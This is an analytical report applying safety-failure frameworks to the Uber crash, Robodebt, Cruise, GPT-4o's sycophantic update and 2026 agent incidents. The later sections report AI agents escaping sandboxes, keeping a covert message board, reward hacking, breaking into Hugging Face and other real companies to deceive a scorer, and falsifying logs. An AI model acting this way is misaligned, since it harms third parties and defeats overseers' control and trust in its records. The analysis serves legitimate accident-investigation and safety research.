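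That left only the operator to prevent a crash. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make logging easier, so that it could run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

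There is some evidence of drift. Uber banned phones in its cars, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban. It fired nine and retrained nine, so managers knew about the violations but did not accept them. They were more tolerant of lapses in their own work. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras that filmed operators, and this operator had never taken a drug test, though Uber's policy required them.

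The evidence for a moving baseline is missing. The NTSB showed that Uber had removed several layers of protection, but not that managers justified one removal by pointing to an earlier one or to months without a serious crash. The cut to one operator was an open change of policy, not a rule that people gradually stopped following. Uber's self-driving unit had also never had much of the demanding standard that eroded at NASA. The unit was only three years old and had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.

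Uber executives and lawyers may also have had a specific warning. In December 2018, the news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had emailed them five days before the crash about frequent accidents and poorly trained operators. The email does not show that anyone hid or overruled the warning, and five days is a short time to respond, even in good faith. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, but another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of them, which an executive could have found reassuring.

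The simplest rival explanation is that the operator was watching her phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight only as contributing factors. But research has consistently found that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so Uber should have expected operators to lose attention. Every safeguard it removed or weakened also made it more dependent on a single operator. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, dropped the braking delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These changes suggest the safeguards had been feasible, though Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

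### Robodebt and the missing legal advice

Robodebt involved much simpler software. Australia's welfare system pays people according to what they earn each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took a person's income for a longer period, often a whole year, from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, and the person could not explain the difference, the department demanded money back. Someone who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when they had no work.

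Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. These figures come from the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

The first warnings came before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Separate policy advice said that it was not. A former Social Services director told the commission that the legal advice was "black and white", SBS reported. Social Services did not share the legal advice with Human Services, the department designing the scheme. The commission found no evidence that Human Services received it at the time, according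 to LSJ, a legal magazine. So far, this looks like structural secrecy.

But Human Services soon knew of the problem. On January 16, 2015, it told its minister that the law might need to change. In February, it told two ministers that Social Services thought the law needed to change. One of them, Scott Morrison, agreed on February 20 that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. By March 3, the departments had a draft for Cabinet with no mention of averaging and a statement that no new law was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on March 25.

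The concealment continued after the scheme's harm became obvious. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting false debts, families in distress and a suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging "as a last resort", but withheld the advice from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for years.

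In August 2018, an outside law firm wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalized the draft or acted on it, and the secretary of Social Services said she first learned of it in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly. The government stopped relying on averages that month, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt. It later agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.75 billion in debts.

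All five signs of suppression are present, and in the right order. The warning came first, then the misleading proposal to Cabinet, and then the harm. The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for possible corruption, and that commission read much of the same record differently. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services staff in 2015 by assuring them the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found too little admissible evidence to refer either of them for prosecution.

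The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It noted that his Cabinet submission contained 51 proposals and that officials had certified this one as needing no change in the law. The two bodies answered different questions, since the commission had to apply a legal definition of corruption, and it had also taken new evidence from more than 40 witnesses. Even so, both examined the case carefully, and six people looked culpable to the first body but only two of them to the commission. A coder working from news stories is unlikely to judge culpability more reliably.

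The rival explanation is incompetence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on a rushed timetable and on his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of welfare law. It also quoted a judge's maxim that a "stuff-up" is usually likelier than a conspiracy. There is good evidence of haste. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director agreed but felt he had no time to wait. This is evidence of production pressure, since the deadline changed how he handled the doubt. Ignorance and haste explain the scheme's design fairly well, but not the false account that officials gave the Ombudsman in 2017, when they had the earlier advice in front of them.

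Drift fits Robodebt less well, because the government made the main change in one budget rather than in small steps, although it later extended the scheme to five more years of tax records. Normalization of deviance depends on nothing bad happening, but Robodebt ran for almost three years after its harm became national news, and officials defended it as a policy they wanted to keep.

### What Cruise told regulators

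On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told officials after the crash. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

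By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. They planned to show each agency a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The video they gave journalists ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

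On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the DMV had seen, but it condemned Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Cruise stressed another of the firm's conclusions, that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators in the October 3 briefings.

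Some evidence supports that conclusion. Cruise employees said the company sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, within hours of its meeting with the agency. They also said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police and fire departments. A company attempting a cover-up would be unlikely to do either. But in November 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. The report had left out the dragging.

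The Cruise case therefore shows most signs of suppression, but only after the accident. Hiding the information could still have contributed to another accident, because other Cruise cars could have made the same dangerous maneuver and kept driving in San Francisco until the suspension three weeks later. If the October 2 accident is treated as a precursor, the regulators were the people who needed to know about it.

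Nobody can code Cruise for drift from this report, because Quinn Emanuel's instructions did not cover the safety of the cars. The law professor Smith (2024) noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none from General Motors, which was also the law firm's client. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the regulators either.

The writer Luu offers a rival explanation in his notes on the report. He argues that the conduct the lawyers found unacceptable is normal at technology companies, and was probably more open than at most big ones. If so, many of the employees involved may have been following industry habits without deciding to deceive anyone. This explains the silence in the briefings better than it explains the false report.

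### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it praised and agreed with users whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later (FXStreet, 2025), and on May 2 published a longer explanation of what had gone wrong.

The usual tests before the release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. Some testers had been more concerned about changes in tone and style. A passage quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence*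 shows that the company considered holding the update back. It went ahead with the release, which it later described as "the wrong call".

The case has little in common with warning suppression. The testers felt that something was wrong but had not identified a specific danger. The people who decided on the launch heard their concern, weighed it against other evidence and gave a reason for going ahead. That is an error of judgment under the rule set out earlier, unless internal messages show that someone understood the problem better than OpenAI has said.

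The release resembles the Challenger launch in some ways. In both cases, experienced people were uneasy but lacked numbers, and managers went ahead partly because the doubters could not show that anything was wrong. The testers' concern about tone may also have been what Turner called a decoy, drawing attention from the real problem. But OpenAI's account covers only one release. To find drift, a coder would need to know whether the company had overruled its testers before, and whether it had become more willing to do so because earlier updates had turned out fine.

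Critics disagree about how bad the decision was. For the programmer Willison (2025), the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, is more sympathetic because models often seem odd during development and the staff had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, nearly all of them favorable. Who is right depends on how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out well. If it happens half the time, the warning was nearly worthless, but only OpenAI could calculate that rate.

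The technical cause is uncertain too. OpenAI first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one employee instead mentioned a standing instruction to the model that had unintended effects. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several individually harmless changes had caused harm in combination.

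This is the weakest of the four records. OpenAI chose what to publish, and no outsider checked it against internal documents. The harm is also the least clearly documented of the four, so the case might count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

### The four cases compared

| | **Uber** | **Robodebt** | **Cruise** | **GPT-4o** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | | | | |
| Prior standard | Partly: some rules, no safety plan | Yes: the law required actual fortnightly income | Cannot be determined | Partly: a known risk, but no test for it |
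| Repetition | Yes | Partly: repeated, but with serious harm | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Cannot be determined | Partly: unease only |
| Acceptance | Partly: punished phone use, let checks lapse | Yes | Cannot be determined | Yes, for one release |
| Moving baseline | Cannot be determined | Partly: extended to more years | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
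| **Suppression** | | | | |
| Specific warning | Yes, according to a news report | Yes, from 2014 | Yes, but after the accident | No |
| Person who had it | Yes, according to the same report | Yes | Yes: over 100 employees | No specific warning to trace |
| Act | Cannot be determined | Yes | Yes: a false report | No |
| Awareness | Cannot be determined | Yes, for two officials | Yes for the dragging; intent disputed for the briefings | Cannot be determined |
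| Blocked recipient | Cannot be determined | Yes: Cabinet, the Ombudsman | Yes: regulators | No |
| **Rival explanation** | A distracted operator | Ignorance and haste; a policy ministers wanted | Poor communication; industry habits | An honest misjudgment; a gap in testing |

Robodebt is the only case that shows a whole template in the right order, and it involved the simplest technology. None of the four cases shows all the signs of drift, but this is weak evidence against drift because half of the drift entries for the three companies are marked "cannot be determined".

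The investigators' findings also depended on what they were looking for. The NTSB judged Uber against a four-part safety management system from aviation and found failures in all four parts. Investigators trained on earlier disasters may see the same weaknesses in a new one and give less weight to causes their training does not cover. Quinn Emanuel's clients asked about disclosure, so the lawyers found failures of disclosure. OpenAI asked why its review process had missed the problem and found that a test was missing.

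These cases are also a selected few. They were investigated because someone died, a government had to repay hundreds of thousands of people, a regulator believed a company had misled it, or a very widely used product changed overnight. Nobody checked the records of the other companies testing self-driving cars in 2018 to see how many had operators who broke phone rules and video that nobody watched, but no fatal crash. Almost the only comparison available is that Cruise and others kept a second operator in the car when Uber did not. Uber restored the second operator, among other safeguards, before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018.

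## Does the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach follow the pattern?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented failure of AI agents so far. On August 26, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report that times many events to the minute, and three outside researchers published their own account of how the agents behaved. This record covers several decisions, whereas OpenAI's post about the flattering ChatGPT update covered only one, so it can show whether staff saw signs of trouble and what they did each time.

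OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments cut off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all had access to an internal store of software packages and began using it to leave each other messages. OpenAI calls this the message board.

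### Ten weeks of signals

These are the main warnings and decisions in OpenAI's report:

- *May 8.* In a training run, an agent without internet access got a task that depended on online files. It tried to reach the internet and failed. On May 12, another agent left the first note asking for a missing file.
- *Around May 26.* Agents succeeded in reaching the internet. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access.
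- *June 27.* A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- *July 4 and 5.* The package store crashed under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
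- *July 7.* Cybersecurity tests resumed. The next day agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board.
- *July 11 to 13.* Agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- *July 19.* Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off another alert. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the runs.
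- *July 20 and 21.* OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach, informed Hugging Face and announced the connection publicly the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring caught the attack, and the company made it public on July 16.

On May 26, well before the July breach, agents in a separate research project used other people's exposed login tokens to create pages on Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) goes further, reporting that agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI has found no evidence that its agents' activity on May 26 is connected to the July breach. The activity still looks like a precursor, since a precursor does not have to cause the later accident.

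### Beside Vaughan's five steps

OpenAI's staff had at least three occasions to respond before the breach. The table compares them with Vaughan's steps. This comparison is an interpretation, and OpenAI does not use these categories.

| Vaughan's step | Late May | June 27 | July 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal of danger** | Yes: message board, disallowed internet access | Yes: security alert | Yes: crash and alert |
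| **Official acknowledgment** | Cannot be determined | Yes: responders investigated | Yes: they opened a security incident |
| **Review of the evidence** | Cannot be determined | Yes: they traced the activity to a test | Yes: they found the store compromised |
| **Official acceptance of the risk** | Cannot be determined | Partly: advice not to stop | No: they repaired the store |
| **Launch, or carrying on** | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the repair |

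The events of June 27 come closest to Vaughan's sequence. Staff had a signal, investigated it, understood a good deal of what was happening and let the run continue. NASA's reviewers wrote down how much erosion they thought an O-ring could survive, but OpenAI has not published its staff's reasons for letting the run continue. The on-call staff may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test were bound to do things that looked like hacking. That would be the kind of acceptance Vaughan described, and it might have been a sensible response to most such alerts. They may instead have trusted the sandbox to hold, or doubted that they had the authority to stop the run.

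The response on July 5 looks more like the putty repair of 1981, which at first seemed to have stopped the O-ring erosion. OpenAI's responders also fixed the fault they had found, which is different from accepting a risk, even if the repair turns out to be inadequate. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed and was reassured.

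Four of the five signs of drift are at least partly present. OpenAI had a standard that the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate in this way. The agents broke it repeatedly, some staff knew, and on June 27 staff tolerated it. The fifth sign, a moving baseline, is missing. OpenAI's account does not show that whoever restarted the tests on July 7 relied on the earlier advice, or on the agents not having done serious harm yet.

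Events also moved faster, though this difference is perhaps less important. About ten weeks passed between the agent's failed attempt on May 8 and OpenAI's public disclosure, while the O-ring problem developed over more than four years of flights. Vaughan's sequence has no fixed length, so a short period could still fit it. Although OpenAI could launch more agents in a few days than NASA launched shuttles in the whole program, drift is a change in people's judgment. The record contains only three occasions on which people at OpenAI had to judge the agents' behavior, possibly handled by three different groups, so one group's tolerance had little opportunity to become the next group's standard.

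### What the leaders did not know

Structural secrecy explains what happened in May and June better than accepted risk does. By early July, an internal team and the people who investigated the June 27 alert had seen the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that during the repairs of July 5 and 6, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders could not have accepted a risk they had not heard about, whereas NASA's senior managers knew that the rings were eroding, even if they did not receive all the reasons for concern.

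The breach also fits Turner's idea of an incubation period. Several groups each held some of the facts, and apparently nobody put them together. The crash may also have been what Turner called a decoy. It was visible and had an identifiable technical cause, and responders dealt with that cause but not with the agents' habit of working together.

One detail supports OpenAI's account. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It would have been an odd question from people who already suspected their own agents. But OpenAI is the only source for what its leaders knew, and not knowing would embarrass them less than knowing and not caring. The messages and incident records from June 27 would be better evidence.

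OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) writes more bluntly in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts staff had received, or how many had been false alarms, so the June 27 advice is hard to judge fairly.

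OpenAI's new rules suggest that it thinks the weakness was in how staff respond to alerts. It now expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 the on-call staff had apparently needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehavior by a model and who may order a pause. Carlucci and colleagues had found that AI companies' published plans lacked these details.

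OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and better detection would not have helped much if staff had responded to it in the same way. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the breach, because the attack came from later runs, but it might have led someone to examine the message board more closely.

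### The employees' emails

In September, a news story suggested that some leaders had heard a warning after all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story based partly on internal messages, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach. They said they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage from the story in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

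OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues, according to the summary in The Straits Times.

If the employees' account is complete, the case meets the earlier test for overruling a warning, because executives dismissed a specific concern to keep a date without addressing its substance. The account is also good evidence of production pressure. OpenAI's own report suggests that the concern was justified, since the company's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on agents that write code inside the company rather than on research runs like the ones that went wrong.

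But the emails were about monitoring in general. Nothing published so far shows that the executives knew agents were communicating with each other or reaching the internet. The employees spoke anonymously, and a short account of an email exchange may omit reasons the executives gave.

Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a car whose maker was accused of tolerating deadly fires to save money. The comparison implies that the executives were amoral calculators, the kind of people Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. A less dramatic reading is that they believed the tests were safe enough and did not want to hear otherwise.

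Suppression and structural secrecy may both have contributed. Executives who turn down better monitoring will probably know less later about what their systems are doing, so their ignorance in July could have been sincere and still partly the result of an earlier choice. Neither template includes this as a stage, though it may be common, since a company that doesn't want to slow down has little incentive to look for reasons to slow down.

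### The model changed too

The model's training is the hardest part of the case to fit into Vaughan's account. During training, a program scores a model's attempts at a task, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Sometimes a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI found many examples when it reviewed the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward.

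OpenAI then measured how this behavior changed during training runs that helped produce the research model. In one run, agents became more likely to probe parts of their environment that were supposed to be off limits. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents that set up a new message board on July 8 ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were still available.

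Leaving the problem alone in May may therefore have done a kind of harm that had no parallel at NASA. Each flight with a damaged ring made engineers more comfortable with damage, but it did not make the next ring more likely to erode. At OpenAI, further training could make the hazard itself worse, even if nobody's standards changed. OpenAI's evidence shows that the behavior increased and that some instances of it earned rewards. It does not establish how much the rewards contributed, because the company did not report training the same model without them for comparison.

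Rasmussen's theory of drift toward easier ways of working fits the breach more closely. The agents may have drifted this way when their assigned tools failed and an unauthorized method earned them points. Vaughan's sequence requires a person to review and tolerate the departure from the rules, but an automatic scorer rewarded this one, so a coder would find no waiver or minutes. The evidence was in the training records, which OpenAI searched for this behavior only after the breach.

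The design of the test made matters worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board. It describes the breach as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents.

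### What the outside researchers could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents rather than the company. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI to help analyze more than a thousand transcripts.

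Starting on July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, agents on the board tended to join quickly, and more than 90 percent of the 533 active there at that stage took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat on the test.

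The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. A coder might therefore record the cause as "stealing answers" based on the first report and "deceiving the scorer" based on the second. This affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to deceive the scorer.

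They also differ on how far to trust the logs. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and report that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of them, though only in small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Still, anyone planning to reconstruct an accident from an agent's records should check that the agent could not alter them.

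The investigation can't confirm the sequence of warnings. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, but all three occasions when OpenAI's staff might have stepped in came before the tests resumed on July 7. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to check it.

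OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. The researchers say that they took no payment and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly credible. But the case for drift or structural secrecy depends almost entirely on what OpenAI chose to publish about itself. In July, METR had proposed much wider access for such investigations.

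### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) covers the most serious case. Irregular, a company that runs tests for Anthropic, had invented a target whose name matched a real website. The instructions told Claude Opus 4.7 that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the invented target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In every run, it eventually recognized that the company was real and continued anyway.

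Turner's model fits this case better. Anthropic and Irregular both started from the false belief that the test environment was closed, and from as early as April they did not notice break-ins that contradicted it. This was not normalization of deviance, because nobody at either company knew that the environment was open. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It later halted some training temporarily and made organizational changes, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

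However, the order differs from Turner's sequence, in which an event that nobody can ignore comes before the harm. Here the harm came first and stayed hidden. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. People may not notice a stolen password as they would a collapsing waste tip, so Turner's later stages may need a different order for computer intrusions.

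Anthropic argues that its case differs from OpenAI's because Claude used an open connection, while OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That is a reasonable account of the open connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognized as real. The cases also share an important weakness, since both companies turned off some of their usual safeguards for the tests and relied on environments that failed to contain the models.

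The databases group these events in ways that could mislead a coder looking for repetition. The AI Incident Database has three entries for Anthropic's cases, all dated July 30, the day of the announcement, because Anthropic had not said when each incident occurred. It has only one entry for the Hugging Face breach, although staff had noticed the behavior of OpenAI's agents repeatedly for weeks. Someone counting these entries might conclude that Anthropic had received repeated warnings and OpenAI had not. The OECD combined Anthropic's cases but gave the Hugging Face breach at least two entries.

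### The database entry and the report

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) describes the Hugging Face breach in two sentences, followed by six dated notes from the editor. According to the description, OpenAI's models got outside their intended network boundaries through a software weakness and reached Hugging Face's systems. The earliest date in the notes is "Early 07/2026". The notes do not mention the internal team's observation in May, the alert of June 27 or the repairs on July 5.

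The page also shows the opening lines of 12 linked reports. One of them, the New York Times story about the employees' emails, appeared a month after OpenAI's technical report. The table uses the signs for all three templates to compare everything visible on the page with the technical report alone. A dash means the record has too little evidence to judge.

| Sign | Database page | OpenAI's technical report |
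|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | | |
| Prior standard | Yes: intended network boundaries | Yes |
| Repetition | — | Yes: late May, June 27, July 5 |
| Knowledge | — | Yes, for some staff |
| Acceptance | — | Partly: advice of June 27 |
| Moving baseline | — | — |
| **Suppression** | | |
| Specific warning | Yes, in the Times story | Partly: a team's observation and an alert |
| Person who had it | Yes, in the Times story: top executives | Partly: unnamed staff |
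| Act | Partly: the Times says executives ignored it | — |
| Awareness | — | — |
| Blocked recipient | — | Yes: leaders of incident response |
| **Cascade** | | |
| Two or more failures | Yes: flawed software, breached sandbox | Yes |
| Causal link | Partly: asserted | Yes |
| Little time or slack | — | Partly: weeks before the breach, hours during it |
| False picture | — | Yes: leaders unaware of the message board |
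| Defeated barrier | Yes: the sandbox | Yes |

A coder could find at least partial evidence of 7 of the 15 signs on the database page and 12 in the report. Without the Times story, the page would show only 4, and 3 of those belong to the cascade. For drift, the page shows only that OpenAI had a standard. A coder working from the description and notes would have no reason to suspect anything happened before July.

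However, OpenAI's report does not mention the employees' emails, which are the main evidence of suppression. Someone who read only that report would probably conclude that information had got lost on its way up, while someone who read only the news might conclude that executives had been told and did not care. The database's practice of collecting reports from different sources is valuable here, but the 12 reports it links to include neither the technical report nor the study by Wijk and colleagues.

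The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) has even less detail. Its summary includes the dates of the attack and the fact that OpenAI did not detect it for days, but nothing about earlier warnings. Three days later, the OECD added *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) to its monitor, which covers the same breach and includes another victim.

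Neither the database page nor OpenAI's report contains evidence of a moving baseline, or of what the executives understood when they answered the employees. That evidence would be in internal messages, and some of it may still become public. Sabin reported that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general from other states asked it to preserve its internal documents.

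## Do AI failures spread from one component or agent to the next?

The Hugging Face breach grew as agents read each other's messages and joined in, but automated systems had been triggering each other long before that. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost almost a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it within about half an hour. The crash is an early entry in the AI Incident Database, and *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's announcement of the database, mentions it first among its examples of harm. It is a good test of the cascade template because investigators could reconstruct it from trading records.

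### How traders' computers set each other off

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. By the afternoon of May 6, worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down, and there were far fewer offers to buy than in the morning. The fall then sped up in the market for E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies:

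- *2:32 p.m.* A mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. Its program aimed for 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
- *2:41 to 2:44.* High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, had bought many of these contracts and now began selling them. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3 percent.
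- *2:45:13 to 2:45:27.* With few other buyers left, high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent.
- *2:45:28.* An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price soon began to rise.

The fund company sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

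Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply, and as these firms withdrew, there were almost no buyers for some sell orders. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' values minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later canceled those trades.

The exchange's pause stopped everyone at once, which gave a tightly coupled market a few seconds of slack. Individual firms were sensibly protecting themselves when they paused, but trading continued with fewer buyers, which made the fall in share prices worse.

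The crash shows most signs of a cascade. One program's selling clearly drove another's, and people had almost no time to step in. Heavy trading also made the market look able to absorb more sales, when much of it was computers trading the same contracts among themselves. It is less clear that the crash contained two failures, as the template requires. Each program did roughly what its owner intended, so this may be the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which nothing broke. This is an interpretation, and the regulators did not use these categories.

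CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-Minis trade, disputed the regulators' emphasis, replying that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the fund was selling. The second figure does little to show that the selling was harmless, because the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of volume, and high-frequency traders were inflating that volume. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. This finding is compatible with a cascade, because trading that does no harm on an ordinary day can spread a fall in prices when buyers are scarce.

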